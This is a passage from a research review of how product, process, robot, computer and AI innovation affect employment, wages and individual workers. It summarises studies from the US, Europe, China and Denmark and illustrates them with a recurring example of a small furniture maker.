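| Product innovation | +13% | +7% (n.s.) | +11% (n.s.) | +16% (n.s.) |
| Process innovation | +25% | +12% (n.s.) | +21% | +41% |
| Organisational innovation | +23% | +14% (n.s.) | +17% | +4% (n.s.) |
| Incremental innovation | +28% | +20% | +24% | +42% |
| Radical innovation | +9% (n.s.) | −2% (n.s.) | +17% | +10% (n.s.) |

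A typical firm in the sample has about 14 permanent staff, so a 25% difference is three or four people.

The fifth outcome, total employment, is not in the table because its figures cannot be right. No firm reports more than about 5,500 permanent or 2,100 temporary workers, yet the largest value for total employment corresponds to about 1.4 million. The total employment figures also imply that incremental innovators have 74% more staff, although they have only 28% more permanent and 20% more temporary staff.

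Asiamah and colleagues suggest that process innovation in these countries often means better use of equipment or faster delivery, with little automation. A firm that removes a bottleneck can expand with the kind of workers it already has. This fits the theory that process innovation can add jobs when it saves little labour. It also means that European or American results may not apply to firms with few machines.

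The evidence is thin for Asiamah and colleagues' claim that radical innovation favours skilled workers. The estimate for skilled workers is statistically significant and the one for unskilled workers is not, but the two differ by less than their margins of error. The same applies to organisational innovation, although the gap looks larger there.

Four of the five types of innovation that Asiamah and colleagues studied went with clearly more permanent staff. Only incremental innovation went with clearly more temporary staff, and that result disappeared when they compared each innovator with its single closest match. At least in this sample, innovators do not seem to use temporary workers in place of permanent ones.

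These comparisons have two large weaknesses. Asiamah and colleagues measured employment at one date, so the gap may arise because larger firms innovate more. They also matched firms by size class, which depends on the number of employees, the outcome they wanted to explain. The percentages therefore compare firms within the same size class and could understate or distort the true gap. Still, the results do not suggest that process innovators have fewer low-skilled jobs. They give only weak support for a rising skilled share, and the study has no information on individual workers.

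### Following workers for years

Much stronger evidence on individuals comes from *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023), which links the text of patents to the later earnings of workers in the United States. It distinguishes labour-saving technology, which does a worker's tasks, from labour-augmenting technology, which helps the worker do them. A single invention can be both. For example, a method for copying DNA helps biochemists and replaces some of the routine work of laboratory technicians.

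#### Measuring exposure from patents

To build the measure, they first had GPT-4, a language model, label each task in the official descriptions of occupations as routine or non-routine. It labelled about 62% of the tasks as routine.

Next they selected breakthrough patents, the top 10% by a measure that favours patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. They then scored how similar each patent's text was to an occupation's routine tasks and, separately, to its non-routine tasks, and kept only the most similar fifth of these pairs. For example, patents for automated car park payment systems were closest to the routine tasks of parking attendants, and a patent for estimating construction costs was closest to the non-routine tasks of architects.

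Finally they added up the scores for all breakthrough patents that firms in the worker's industry received in a given year:

labour-saving exposure = routine share of tasks × log(1 + sum of similarity scores for routine tasks)

Labour-augmenting exposure uses non-routine tasks in the same way. The logarithm keeps a few industries with very many patents from dominating the results.

Kogan and colleagues assumed that patents close to routine tasks are labour-saving, and checked this assumption against employment. Employment fell where exposure to labour-saving patents was high and rose where exposure to labour-augmenting patents was high.

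#### Jobs, newcomers and people already there

They combined this measure with earnings records from the US Social Security Administration. The data contain about 2.8 million yearly observations from 1981 to 2016 on workers aged 25 to 55, including those who changed employer or occupation. Kogan and colleagues compared workers of similar age and past earnings who were in the same industry but different occupations, or in the same occupation but different industries.

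The table shows what happens when exposure rises from the median to the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of workers exceed.

| | Labour-saving | Labour-augmenting |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation within its industry, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Employment in that group, over ten years | −2.7% to −3.9% | Rises, and explains most of the gain in total pay |
| Average earnings in that group, over ten years | −0.7% to −1.7% | No clear change |
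| Earnings of workers already in the job, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
| Earnings of newcomers, relative to similar workers before them | No clear change | +2.4% to +4.1% |

Labour-saving technology reduces both employment and earnings in the occupations exposed to it. This is some of the best evidence that innovation removes certain jobs, but those jobs are routine rather than low-skilled. Occupations in the middle of the pay scale were the most exposed to labour-saving technology, and office workers were among the most affected. Well-paid occupations were the most exposed to labour-augmenting technology, so employment shifted towards better-paid work.

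When technology augments labour, the occupation grows and newcomers earn more, but the people already there earn less. Kogan and colleagues explain this by skills specific to one generation of technology. An architect who spent twenty years mastering one way of estimating costs loses part of that advantage when software changes the method, while a new architect is already trained on the software.

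The age pattern supports this explanation. Labour-augmenting technology had almost no effect on the earnings of workers aged 25 to 35, but reduced those of older workers. It made no difference to people who earned less than the median for their occupation and industry, but reduced the earnings of the top 5% by 4.6%. Graduates lost about half a percentage point more than other workers. Losses from labour-saving technology were similar at every age, education level and position on the pay scale.

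Even when skilled workers make up a growing share of a firm's workforce, some of them can lose out. For example, a firm can employ more architects than before and still leave its most experienced architects worse off.

The result for newcomers is less certain. Kogan and colleagues had only about 57,500 observations of newcomers and could not see exactly when a person changed occupation. People also choose to move into growing jobs, and those who do may be unusually able.

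#### Why averages miss the losses

Most of the earnings loss from labour-saving technology does not show up in occupation averages. Over five years, average earnings in exposed occupations fell by about 0.4%, while individual exposed workers' earnings fell by 2.2% to 2.9%. Occupation averages fall less partly because lower-paid workers leave, which raises the average pay of those who remain even if nobody gets a rise.

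Losses are also uneven across individual workers. Kogan and colleagues counted a worker as having lost a job if the worker changed employer and had earnings growth in the bottom fifth. About 17% of workers lost jobs in this sense over five years, and higher labour-saving exposure raised that share by 1.1 percentage points. Workers who lost jobs earned about 60% less than before, so the extra job losses account for roughly half of the average fall in earnings. The 2.5% average loss therefore reflects a severe loss for about one more worker in a hundred and a small loss for most others.

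#### Gains for other workers

Other workers in the same industry often gained. When an industry's overall exposure rose by one standard deviation, its productivity grew by about six percentage points more over five years. All its workers' earnings rose by about 2.5%, before counting the direct effects on exposed workers. Whether a directly exposed worker gained overall depends on the size of both effects. This estimate relies on comparing industries that may have been growing at different rates for other reasons.

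#### How far the results can be trusted

Kogan and colleagues tested whether firms develop labour-saving technology for occupations that are already in trouble or overpaid. Past wage growth did not predict later exposure. They also predicted each industry's patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology, which should have little to do with the current job market for, say, claims clerks. Estimates based on these predictions were similar, although in the strictest version the loss for existing workers from labour-augmenting technology was no longer statistically significant.

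The more serious limitation is that Kogan and colleagues did not observe whether anybody used the technology. They dated it by when the patent office issued the patent, and assigned it to the industry of the firm that owned the patent. But the workers it affects may be in a different industry, as when an electronics firm patents a payment machine that replaces car park attendants. They got similar results when they assigned patents to customer industries instead.

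This also makes the study hard to compare with innovation surveys. The payment machine is a product innovation for the electronics firm but a process innovation for the car park, so labour-saving and labour-augmenting technology do not correspond to process and product innovation. In some ways the study is closer to an exposure study, although it follows individuals wherever they go. The few European studies of how individual workers fare after automation found mixed results.

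### When a rival innovates

Workers can also lose when another firm innovates. In *Winners and Losers*, Green, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used similar American records to compare what happens to workers when their own employer innovates with what happens when its competitors do. They valued each patent by how much the owner's share price moved when the patent office granted it.

A firm's own innovations raised its profits, and competitors' innovations lowered them by a similar amount. The earnings of the firm's existing workers rose by about 1.4% when its own innovation raised profits by 10%, but fell by about 2.9% when a competitor's innovation lowered profits by 10%.

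Green and colleagues attribute the difference to new hires, who receive part of the extra payroll when a firm grows. When it shrinks, existing workers bear the whole loss. Most of them lost a little and a minority lost a lot, with higher-paid workers the most exposed.

The ten jobs that the furniture maker took from rivals through business stealing cancel out in the industry total, but the workers who lost those jobs can still be worse off. A designer who loses a job at a rival may have to accept lower pay at the furniture maker, or may live too far away to work there. If the furniture maker hires someone else instead, an innovation survey would count that as a job created.

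*Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same research, found that large falls in earnings were more pronounced after process improvements than after other innovations, and were concentrated among workers who changed employer. This is direct evidence that individual workers lose more from new processes, but it covers only patented innovations, and most new processes, such as a furniture maker's first cutting line, are not patented by the firm that adopts them.

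## Robot and computer studies: what they measure and what they find

Robot studies measure the use of machines more directly than innovation surveys, which record whether a firm changed how it produces, or patent studies, which record the invention of machines. Suppliers know how many robots they sold, and the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, surveys them every year to compile the number of robots in use by country and industry.

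In robot studies, a machine counts as an industrial robot if it runs automatically and its owner can reprogram it for several tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. Cranes and looms do not count. A furniture maker's cutting line that only saws probably would not count either, but an arm that sands table tops one week and packs chairs the next would. Robot studies therefore cover a narrow and unusually labour-saving kind of process innovation. The robots are also concentrated in a few industries. According to *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), car makers had 38% of all robots and electronics firms another 15%.

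### Building the exposure measure

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied how robots affected jobs in 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Nobody publishes the number of robots in each zone, so they estimated how many each zone was likely to get, based on the industries its people worked in before robots arrived.

They first calculated how fast each of 19 industries took up robots between 1993 and 2007, a figure they call adjusted penetration:

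adjusted penetration = (robots in 2007 − robots in 1993) / workers in 1990 − output growth × robots in 1993 / workers in 1990

The subtraction removes the robots that an industry needed to keep up with its growth. Suppose a country's car industry had 100,000 workers in 1990, 2,000 robots in 1993 and 8,000 in 2007, and its output grew by 50%. It added 60 robots per thousand workers. Growth alone would have required 1,000 more robots, or 10 per thousand workers, so the adjusted penetration is 50 robots per thousand workers.

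A region's exposure is the average of these industry figures, weighted by each industry's share of the region's jobs in 1970:

exposure = sum over all industries of (share of jobs in 1970 × adjusted penetration)

Take two imaginary regions, one with a car plant and one without:

| Industry | Adjusted penetration, robots per thousand workers | Region A: share of jobs | Region A: exposure | Region B: share of jobs | Region B: exposure |
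|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 50 | 4% | 2.00 | 0% | 0 |
| Metal products | 10 | 5% | 0.50 | 5% | 0.50 |
| Furniture | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Everything else | 0 | 86% | 0 | 85% | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | 2.55 | 100% | 0.60 |

A car plant with only 4% of region A's jobs accounts for most of the region's exposure. The formula doesn't include whether anyone in region A bought a robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo could check this only indirectly, and found more companies that install and program robots in the more exposed zones.

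Using American robot counts for the calculation would be risky. US car makers may have bought robots because their unions pushed up wages, or a recession in Detroit may have changed both hiring and robot purchases. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore calculated adjusted penetration from data for Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the US in robotics, and used it as an instrument for American exposure. Problems specific to Detroit should have little influence on how many robots Italian factories install. The method would still fail if something other than robots hurt the same industries in both the US and these European countries.

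### Fewer jobs in exposed regions

Between 1990 and 2007, each extra robot per thousand workers in the European-based measure was associated with a fall of 0.45 percentage points in the share of the population with a private-sector job. A region with about two more robots per thousand workers than another would lose roughly 0.9 points relative to it, or about 2,600 jobs in a region of 300,000 people.

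An extra robot on the European measure predicted 1.15 extra robots on the American one, so the effect per American robot is 0.45 divided by 1.15, or 0.39 points, with a standard error of 0.09. Hourly wages fell by 0.77%. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so these figures describe the effect of fourteen years of robot adoption in an average region. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the effect of Chinese imports was about two and a half times as large.

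The loss amounts to about six jobs per robot, including jobs held by people who never worked near one, because builders, shops and personal services in exposed regions also cut staff when local incomes fell. Machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders lost the most jobs, and no other group of occupations clearly grew. About three quarters of the additional people without work stopped looking for it, so unemployment figures alone would leave out most of the loss.

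Comparing regions cannot show how robots affect national employment. If robots make cars cheaper, buyers in every region benefit, and the comparison misses that benefit. Acemoglu and Restrepo account for it with a model of trade between regions, in which they assume that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%. In the model, each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, which amounts to 3.3 jobs lost per robot. For 120,000 additional robots, that is a loss of about 400,000 jobs. They recommend more caution with this estimate than with the local one because it depends on the model's assumptions.

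The local result holds up in several tests. Regions that later became exposed had no unusual trend in jobs or wages between 1970 and 1990. The car industry is a bigger concern, because its share of local employment explains 67% of the differences in exposure between regions, so anything else that hurt American car towns after 1990 could look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects separately and found −0.46 for robots in the car industry and −0.37 for robots in all others. The second estimate is less precise but still clearly below zero.

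The effect on jobs also seems to fade. Over 1990–2014 the estimated loss was 0.25 points rather than 0.39, while the estimated fall in wages was larger, at 1.1%. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that lower wages brought some of the jobs back.

### Smaller losses in other comparisons

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, used the same robot counts and reached a milder conclusion. They compared industries across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Their instrument was replaceability, or how much of an industry's work consisted of tasks that robots can do, measured before robots became common. Robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker and lowered output prices. They did not significantly reduce total employment, though the share of low-skilled workers fell. In the 2015 working paper, Graetz and Michaels also found that robots raised wages, whereas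 Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots lowered them.

The regional study counts the jobs lost when a shop near a car plant closes, but the study that compares industries misses them. That study also misses any jobs that cheaper cars create in other industries.

Differences between countries may explain part of the gap. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, report that Dauth and co-authors (2021) found smaller manufacturing job losses in Germany than in the United States, and that growth in other local jobs made up for them. Another multi-country study, by Autor and Salomons (2018), found that automation displaced workers in the industries that introduced it, but that other industries and higher overall demand offset the loss. Job losses inside automating industries therefore look better established than job losses in the whole economy, for which the American study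 is the main evidence here.

Even in the American data, industries that adopted more robots increased their value added faster than other industries between 1992 and 2007, although their employment fell relative to those industries.

### Firms that buy robots

Studies of individual firms seem to contradict the regional results, because firms that buy robots usually hire. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Acemoglu and colleagues linked Dutch customs and trade records to firms' accounts and tax data for 2009–2020, and counted a firm as an adopter once it imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots. *Robots and Work* covers American manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022.

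| | Spain | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at adopters | +20% to 25% within four years | +15% | Rises |
| Employment at adopters | +10% | +4% | +15% |
| Labour's share of costs (Spain) or value added (Netherlands) | −5 to −7 points | −5 points | Not reported |
| Employment at competitors without robots | −10% when robot users' share of industry sales rises from zero to one half | Falls | Falls |

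The Spanish figures for adopters come from an earlier version of the study, *Robots and firms*, and the figure for competitors comes from VoxEU's summary, *Robots and firms*. The American figures come from *Robots and Work*.

Output rose by much more than employment, which suggests that adopters saved labour. If a Dutch adopter makes 15% more with 4% more staff, it needs roughly 10% less labour per unit of output, and the Spanish figures imply a reduction of 8% to 12%. Adopters therefore displace a good deal of labour but gain enough sales to hire anyway, much like the process-only innovators in the German survey data. This calculation assumes that robots caused the whole change, and it would overstate the labour saving if adopters also raised their prices.

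Some of the growth would have happened without robots. In Spain, larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt them, and firms with many skilled workers were less likely. To account for these differences, the study of Spanish firms compared changes over time and gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters before adoption. Reverse causation remains possible, because a firm may buy robots just after winning a large order.

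#### Jobs at competitors

Business stealing is harder to dismiss here than for product innovators, because all three studies found that competitors lost jobs. Suppose a Spanish industry has 1,000 jobs, half of them in firms that later buy robots and end up with half the industry's sales. The adopters add 50 jobs (10%) and the other firms lose 50 (10%), so the industry still has 1,000 jobs.

That is probably the favourable reading. Koch and colleagues measured adopters' gain relative to firms that did not adopt. If those firms shrank by 10%, adopters could be 10% ahead of them with almost no new staff, and the industry would lose about 55 of its 1,000 jobs. The true figure depends on how many of the comparison firms were direct competitors. *Robots and Work* found a negligible effect on total employment in American industries, because gains and losses cancelled out.

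The results of French studies depend on which machines they measure. Acemoglu and colleagues cite two French studies of robots and automation in which adopters grew at their rivals' expense. They also cite Aghion and co-authors (2021), who measured investment in industrial equipment and found more jobs even for unskilled production workers. Industrial equipment includes machines that automate nothing, such as a better oven or a bigger compressor, and a researcher who counts these along with robots should expect a better result for workers.

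### The workers already there

The Dutch tax records cover 333,000 people who had worked in industry, so they also show how individual workers fared. Acemoglu and colleagues separated workers whose tasks a robot could take over, such as those in routine blue-collar jobs, from other workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that after a firm adopted robots, hourly wages were 5.4% lower for the directly affected workers and 3.4% higher for the others. Much of that difference came from who worked at adopting firms, which had employed people with higher earning potential in non-automated jobs even before the robots came. Comparing each person only with the same person at other times reduced the loss to 1% and the gain to 1.5%. The researchers describe this as a reduction of about half, which is roughly right for the gain but too small for the loss.

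A 1% loss is small, but it covers only people who still had a job. Directly affected workers were also less likely to stay employed and worked fewer hours. Robots at competing firms had a similar effect. Directly affected workers lost, while the wages of the others rose. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that demand for the other workers increased across the industry.

Bessen and co-authors (2025) studied automation more broadly, using data on Dutch firms' spending on it. *Digital skill adoption and employment dynamics* (Jensen and Schneider, 2026) summarises their results: people employed at a firm when it automated became more likely to leave and worked fewer days afterwards. The losses were concentrated in smaller firms and among older and middle-educated workers. This adds some support to the Spanish panel result that new machinery reduces employment mainly in smaller firms, though the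 Dutch result concerns existing staff rather than headcount.

The skills a job requires can change while its title stays the same. *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand* (Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder, 2026) compares Danish firms' investments in automation with their job advertisements. Between 14% and 39% of the change in the skills firms asked for happened within occupations, so counting workers by occupation would miss it. For example, a firm might still advertise for an assembler but now want one who can program a robot.

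### Computers and routine work

Computers do not seem to reduce employment the way robots do. Bessen and co-authors found no losses for existing staff when firms invested in conventional computer equipment. In the American regional data, exposure to growing investment in information technology was almost unrelated to employment and was associated with slightly higher wages.

Computers change which jobs exist. The standard explanation is that the effect depends on a job's tasks. A program can follow rules, so it can take over routine work such as filing, bookkeeping or checking invoices, while it helps people whose work is analysis or negotiation. It has little effect on the work of cleaners or care workers. Jensen and Schneider credit Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) with showing that computers replaced routine clerical tasks and supported analytical and interactive ones, and Autor and Dorn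 (2013) with showing that the spread of computers was associated with fewer routine jobs in the middle of the skill range and more jobs at both ends.

A fall in the share of routine jobs does not show whether total employment rose or fell. For example, a region might have 300 low-paid service jobs, 400 routine office and factory jobs and 300 professional jobs, and ten years later have 340, 310 and 350. The routine share has dropped from 40% to 31%, but the total is still 1,000. The share would have fallen by the same amount if the total had grown to 1,200 or shrunk to 800 with the same final proportions. Graetz and Michaels's finding on low-skilled workers has the same limit, because it concerns those workers' share of employment.

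Robots and computers also affect different groups. *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (World Economic Forum, 2015), a summary of Graetz and Michaels's work, reports that robots mainly reduced the hours of low-skilled workers, while information technology helped high-skilled workers at the expense of middle-skilled workers. A debate about whether "technology" harms low-skilled workers can therefore stay unresolved if one side means robots and the other means computers.

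#### Danish demand for digital skills

Jensen and Schneider measured a firm's digital investment by the share of its job advertisements that mentioned a digital skill, from spreadsheets to programming. They collected about 450,000 Danish advertisements from 2008 to 2019, placed by more than 7,500 private firms with over 20 employees outside the IT industry. They used language models to extract the skills each advertisement asked for and identify the digital ones. Firms that spent a larger share of their sales on IT did score higher on this measure.

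They then related employment to this share in every year from four years before to four years after:

employment in year t = sum over k from −4 to 4 of (effect at lag k × digital share in year t − k) + fixed features of the firm + conditions in its industry and region that year + error

A negative k refers to advertisements the firm had yet to place. These did not predict employment. If they had, the firm would probably have been growing for another reason. After a 10-point rise in the digital share, employment was 0.2% higher in the same year and 0.6% higher from the next year on.

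The average firm in the sample had about 103 employees, so 0.6% of its workforce is less than one job. The measure is also noisy for a typical firm, which placed about five advertisements a year. One more advertisement asking for spreadsheet skills can raise its digital share by 20 percentage points.

The gains were mostly among managers, professionals, technicians and clerical staff, at 0.6% to 1% per 10 points. Jensen and Schneider found no significant change for sales and service workers, craft workers, machine operators or people in elementary jobs. The rise in clerical jobs is hard to reconcile with the theory of routine work, under which they should shrink. Perhaps clerks who use software well were still in demand, or firms that were cutting clerks did not need to advertise.

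A real weakness of the measure is that it misses software that leaves no trace in job advertisements. A furniture maker that installs an invoicing program, lets two clerks go and hires nobody does not count as a digital investor. Jensen and Schneider argue that these omissions make their estimates too low, but they could also make them too high if the unrecorded purchases were the ones that replaced people. Jensen and Schneider treat the results as associations, since something else about a firm could drive both its hiring and its digital spending.

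Even where total employment holds up, workers in shrinking occupations have to move into growing ones. Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli (2026), in *Digitalization, Change in Skill Distance Between Occupations and Occupational Mobility*, found that digital technology in the 2010s made the skills of some pairs of occupations more alike and those of others less alike. On balance, these changes created barriers that slowed the movement of workers out of shrinking occupations.

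### Choosing between a machine and a new chair

Suppose the furniture maker with 60 employees can afford either a robot or the launch of a new chair, and the owner wants to know which would lead to more jobs. The regional estimate of six jobs lost per robot doesn't help, because it includes jobs at builders, shops and other factories in the region. Exposure is also the same for every factory in a region, whether or not it buys a robot.

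The firm studies come closer. A gain of 4% to 15% would mean two to nine more people. But these studies compare firms that bought robots with firms that did not, and none of the three estimates the effect of spending the same money on a new product. They also don't separate firms that bought a robot to make their old products more cheaply from firms that needed one to make something new. If car makers install robots whenever they launch a model, some of the jobs credited to the robots are due to the new model. In that case, an owner who wants a robot only for the existing tables should expect a smaller gain than two to nine people.

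There is more evidence on what happens to firms that don't buy robots. If competitors with robots come to account for half the industry's sales, the Spanish estimate implies that a firm without one loses about 10% of its jobs, or six jobs at this firm. Buying a robot might protect those jobs but change who holds them, with sanders at greater risk than designers. A successful new chair might also protect them. Researchers could test that by linking records of robot purchases to the same firms' answers in innovation surveys, then comparing how employment changed at firms with and without new products after their rivals automated.

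## Firms that adopt AI: what they use it for and what happens to their jobs

AI software has a wider range of uses than a robot arm. The furniture maker's office staff could use it to answer customers' emails and check invoices, a process innovation that would save clerical hours. The designers could use the same software to offer chairs drawn to fit a customer's kitchen, a new service that would give the workshop more to make. If new products and new processes affect jobs differently, a firm's reason for adopting AI should predict what happens to its staff better than whether it adopted AI.

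"AI" also covers a wide range of tools. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used some form of AI. The most common use was generating text, at 41% of firms. About 30% used it to process data and a similar share to create visual content, while only 9% used it in robotics.

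### What firms want from AI

Some of the most detailed evidence on purpose comes from the Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises, which the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission run together. In December 2025 it covered 5,067 firms in 12 euro area countries. Firms rated their use of AI on a scale from "not currently in use" to "significant use", and the 3,268 users then picked their two main reasons from a list of five. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, report the answers:

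| Reason for using AI | Share | Closest type of innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Improve core processes | 33% | Process |
| Improve supporting processes, such as administration | 28% | Process |
| Reduce personnel costs | 15% | Process |
| Support research, development or innovation | 13% | Mostly product |
| Expand the range of products or services | 10% | Product |

About three quarters of the reasons firms give for adopting AI concern processes. AI is so far mainly a process innovation in these firms, and only a minority of the firms say they want fewer staff.

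That minority may be larger than its reported share suggests, because the shares seem to be of all answers rather than of firms. Each firm could give two reasons, yet the shares add up to 99%. If every user gave two answers, nearly 30% named personnel costs.

What firms use AI for varies by industry and size. In information technology and research, 18% of the answers were about expanding the range of products or services and 23% about innovation, but only 9% about cutting personnel costs. In wholesale and retail trade, 21% were about cutting personnel costs. Firms with fewer than ten staff were more likely than large ones to want new products or services (14% against 9%) and cared less about cutting personnel costs.

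### Hiring and the reason for using AI

Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the same survey to see whether AI users were hiring. Firms reported in the June 2025 round whether they had invested in AI, and in the December 2025 round how much they used it. Two thirds used it but only a quarter had invested, since a firm can start with a free online tool.

Lebastard and Sondermann analysed whether a firm's headcount had risen, fallen or stayed the same in the current quarter. They used an ordered probit, a statistical model for answers with a natural order, to estimate how far each characteristic of a firm shifts the probability of each answer. Besides AI, they included the firm's size, age, country and sector, its recent changes in turnover, profitability and investment, its economic outlook and its investment plans.

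Overall, firms that used AI were no more or less likely to add staff than firms that did not. Firms that used it intensively were about 4% more likely to add staff, and firms that had invested in it were nearly 2% more likely. The 4% is a difference in percentage points, so if 20 in 100 comparable non-users had added staff, about 24 in 100 intensive users would have. Small firms account for the effect, and AI made no difference among large firms.

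Whether AI use went with more or less hiring depended on why firms used it. Firms that used it for research and innovation were more likely to hire, and they drove the overall result. Firms that used it to cut labour costs were less likely to hire and more likely to lay people off. Lebastard and Sondermann argue that this second group, which they put at 15% of users, was too small to offset the hiring by other firms.

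A firm's purpose in adopting AI predicts what happens to its jobs in these data, in the direction that the distinction between products and processes suggests. It is much less clear whether AI causes the difference. A firm in trouble may already plan to cut staff and tick "reduce personnel costs" for that reason. A firm with a promising product in development will hire engineers whether or not it adopts AI. The survey records the firm's motive and its headcount at about the same time, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from what the firm already intended.

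The 4% figure also depends on what the analysis controls for. Ferrando and colleagues adjusted only for size, sector and country, and found that intensive users were 21 percentage points more likely than non-users to report more staff. The two analyses differ in other ways, but most of the drop from 21 to 4 probably comes from the second analysis's extra controls for turnover, profits and investment. Firms that are already doing well seem more likely to use AI intensively.

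But because the model controls for turnover, it leaves out most compensation, like the Spanish panel study that held value added constant. The 4% is therefore not the total effect of AI on hiring either.

AI is unlikely to have added many jobs so far by lowering prices. Intensive users expected to raise their prices over the next year by 0.85 percentage points more than non-users, and Ferrando and colleagues found no sign that AI users planned to cut prices. Any jobs that AI adds at these firms probably come from better or additional products, or from setting up the technology.

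### Production, security and paperwork

In a French study, *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) used a survey that asks firms where they apply AI: marketing or sales, production, administration, management, logistics, computer security or human resources. They used employment records from 2014 to 2022 to compare changes at 232 firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with changes at 636 non-adopters, matching firms to others in the same industry.

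On average, employment and sales at adopters both rose by about 5% relative to non-adopters, so sales per worker hardly changed. At firms that bought robots, by contrast, output grew much faster than employment.

Changes in employment differed by what firms used AI for. Aghion and colleagues found that in occupations earlier researchers had classed as easy to replace with AI, employment grew at firms that used AI for production or computer security and fell slightly at firms that used it for administration. In occupations with little exposure to AI, employment grew at firms that used it for production and fell at firms that used it for marketing and sales.

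All seven uses are business functions, so a survey under the 2018 definitions would count each as a process innovation. Knowing that a firm adopted AI for a process is therefore not enough to predict whether it will need more people. This fits the theory, in which a process that saves timber adds jobs but one that saves only labour usually does not. An AI system that spots faulty planks could let the furniture maker sell more tables, while one that files invoices mostly saves a clerk's time.

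The results by use are less secure than the 5%. Seven uses and three occupational groups give 21 estimates from only 232 adopters, so some will look positive or negative by chance. Aghion and colleagues report in the online appendix that the shares of the three groups did not change after adoption. Growth was spread across all three, so AI did not visibly shift firms towards the jobs it was supposed to help.

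Differences between adopters and non-adopters make it harder to tell whether AI caused the changes in employment. Adopters had an average of 108 employees and non-adopters 35, and adopters employed twice the share of highly skilled workers. Comparing changes over time accounts for lasting differences like these, but not for an event that both raised a firm's sales and led it to adopt AI, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. They note that in earlier work on automation, the same method gave results close to instrumental-variable estimates. The firms also adopted AI before the arrival of generative AI, which writes text and code, so the results may not apply to the tools that most firms have bought since.

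### AI and new products

Older American research by Babina and co-authors (2024), cited by Yotzov and colleagues, links firms' investment in AI to new products and higher company value. Aghion and colleagues add that the same team found employment gains both in the firms and in their industries. The industry gains suggest that adopters did not simply take jobs from competitors.

Babina and co-authors measured AI investment from workers' CVs and job postings, so they mostly captured firms that hired AI specialists and would have missed a furniture maker that only subscribes to AI software. Firms that build their own systems may be the most likely to put AI into what they sell, and their experience may not apply to firms that buy ready-made software.

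*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap by studying small Chinese online sellers. It uses the complete records of an e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024 the system could write listings and edit product images and videos, and from July it could also suggest products and suppliers, compare a shop with its competitors and help with customer service. Sellers had one month free and then paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

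Barwick and colleagues matched adopters with similar non-adopters among firms selling less than 5 million yuan a year. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mainly because the number of orders rose by 47.0%. Adopters reached more customers, renewed their product lines faster and spent less staff time on each order. The smallest firms gained the most in proportion to their size.

The same tool was both a process innovation and a source of new products, and the headline results do not separate the two or include headcount. If orders rise by 47%, total staff time rises unless time per order falls by more than 32%. A reduction that large is possible for writing listings but seems unlikely for packing parcels, so the typical adopter may well have needed more hours of work. In a shop with one or two people, the owner could work those hours without hiring anyone.

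This is stronger causal evidence than the European surveys offer. The platform recorded who used which function and when, so the data don't rely on people's memory or their reading of a survey question, and an instrumental-variable estimate confirmed the matched comparison. The gains could still be business stealing, since a better listing can draw a buyer from another shop. Barwick and colleagues tested for this by comparing product categories. In categories where buyers and sellers had struggled most to get good information about each other, existing firms sold more, more firms entered and more new products appeared. They conclude that AI expanded the market. Sales on the platform did grow, but some of those buyers might otherwise have bought from another platform or a local shop.

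### Fewer hires at Danish adopters

The most worrying result for jobs comes from Denmark. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by economists at the Danish central bank, combines a yearly survey of firms' technology use with a register of every wage payment in the country. Eurostat dropped its questions on AI in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them, so the economists could identify firms that first used AI in 2023 and follow them month by month.

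They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022 and extended it forward. They then measured how far actual employment deviated from that trend, and compared the deviations at firms that adopted AI with those at firms in the same narrow industry that reported no AI use.

| Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 | Employment relative to expected path |
|---|---|
| All adopters, after two years | −6% |
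| All adopters, late 2025 | −11% |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, late 2025 | about −15% |
| Larger adopters, late 2025 | No clear change |
| Jobs in AI-exposed occupations at adopters | about −25% |
| Other jobs at adopters | −7% |

A full-time equivalent counts two half-time workers as one. Wages did not change.

A firm can be below the path with almost no fall in staff. Suppose the furniture maker had 60 staff at the start of 2023 and had been growing by 5% a year. At that rate it would have had about 69 by the end of 2025. A shortfall of 15% leaves it with 59. That is ten fewer than expected, but the firm is only one person smaller than before and may have dismissed nobody.

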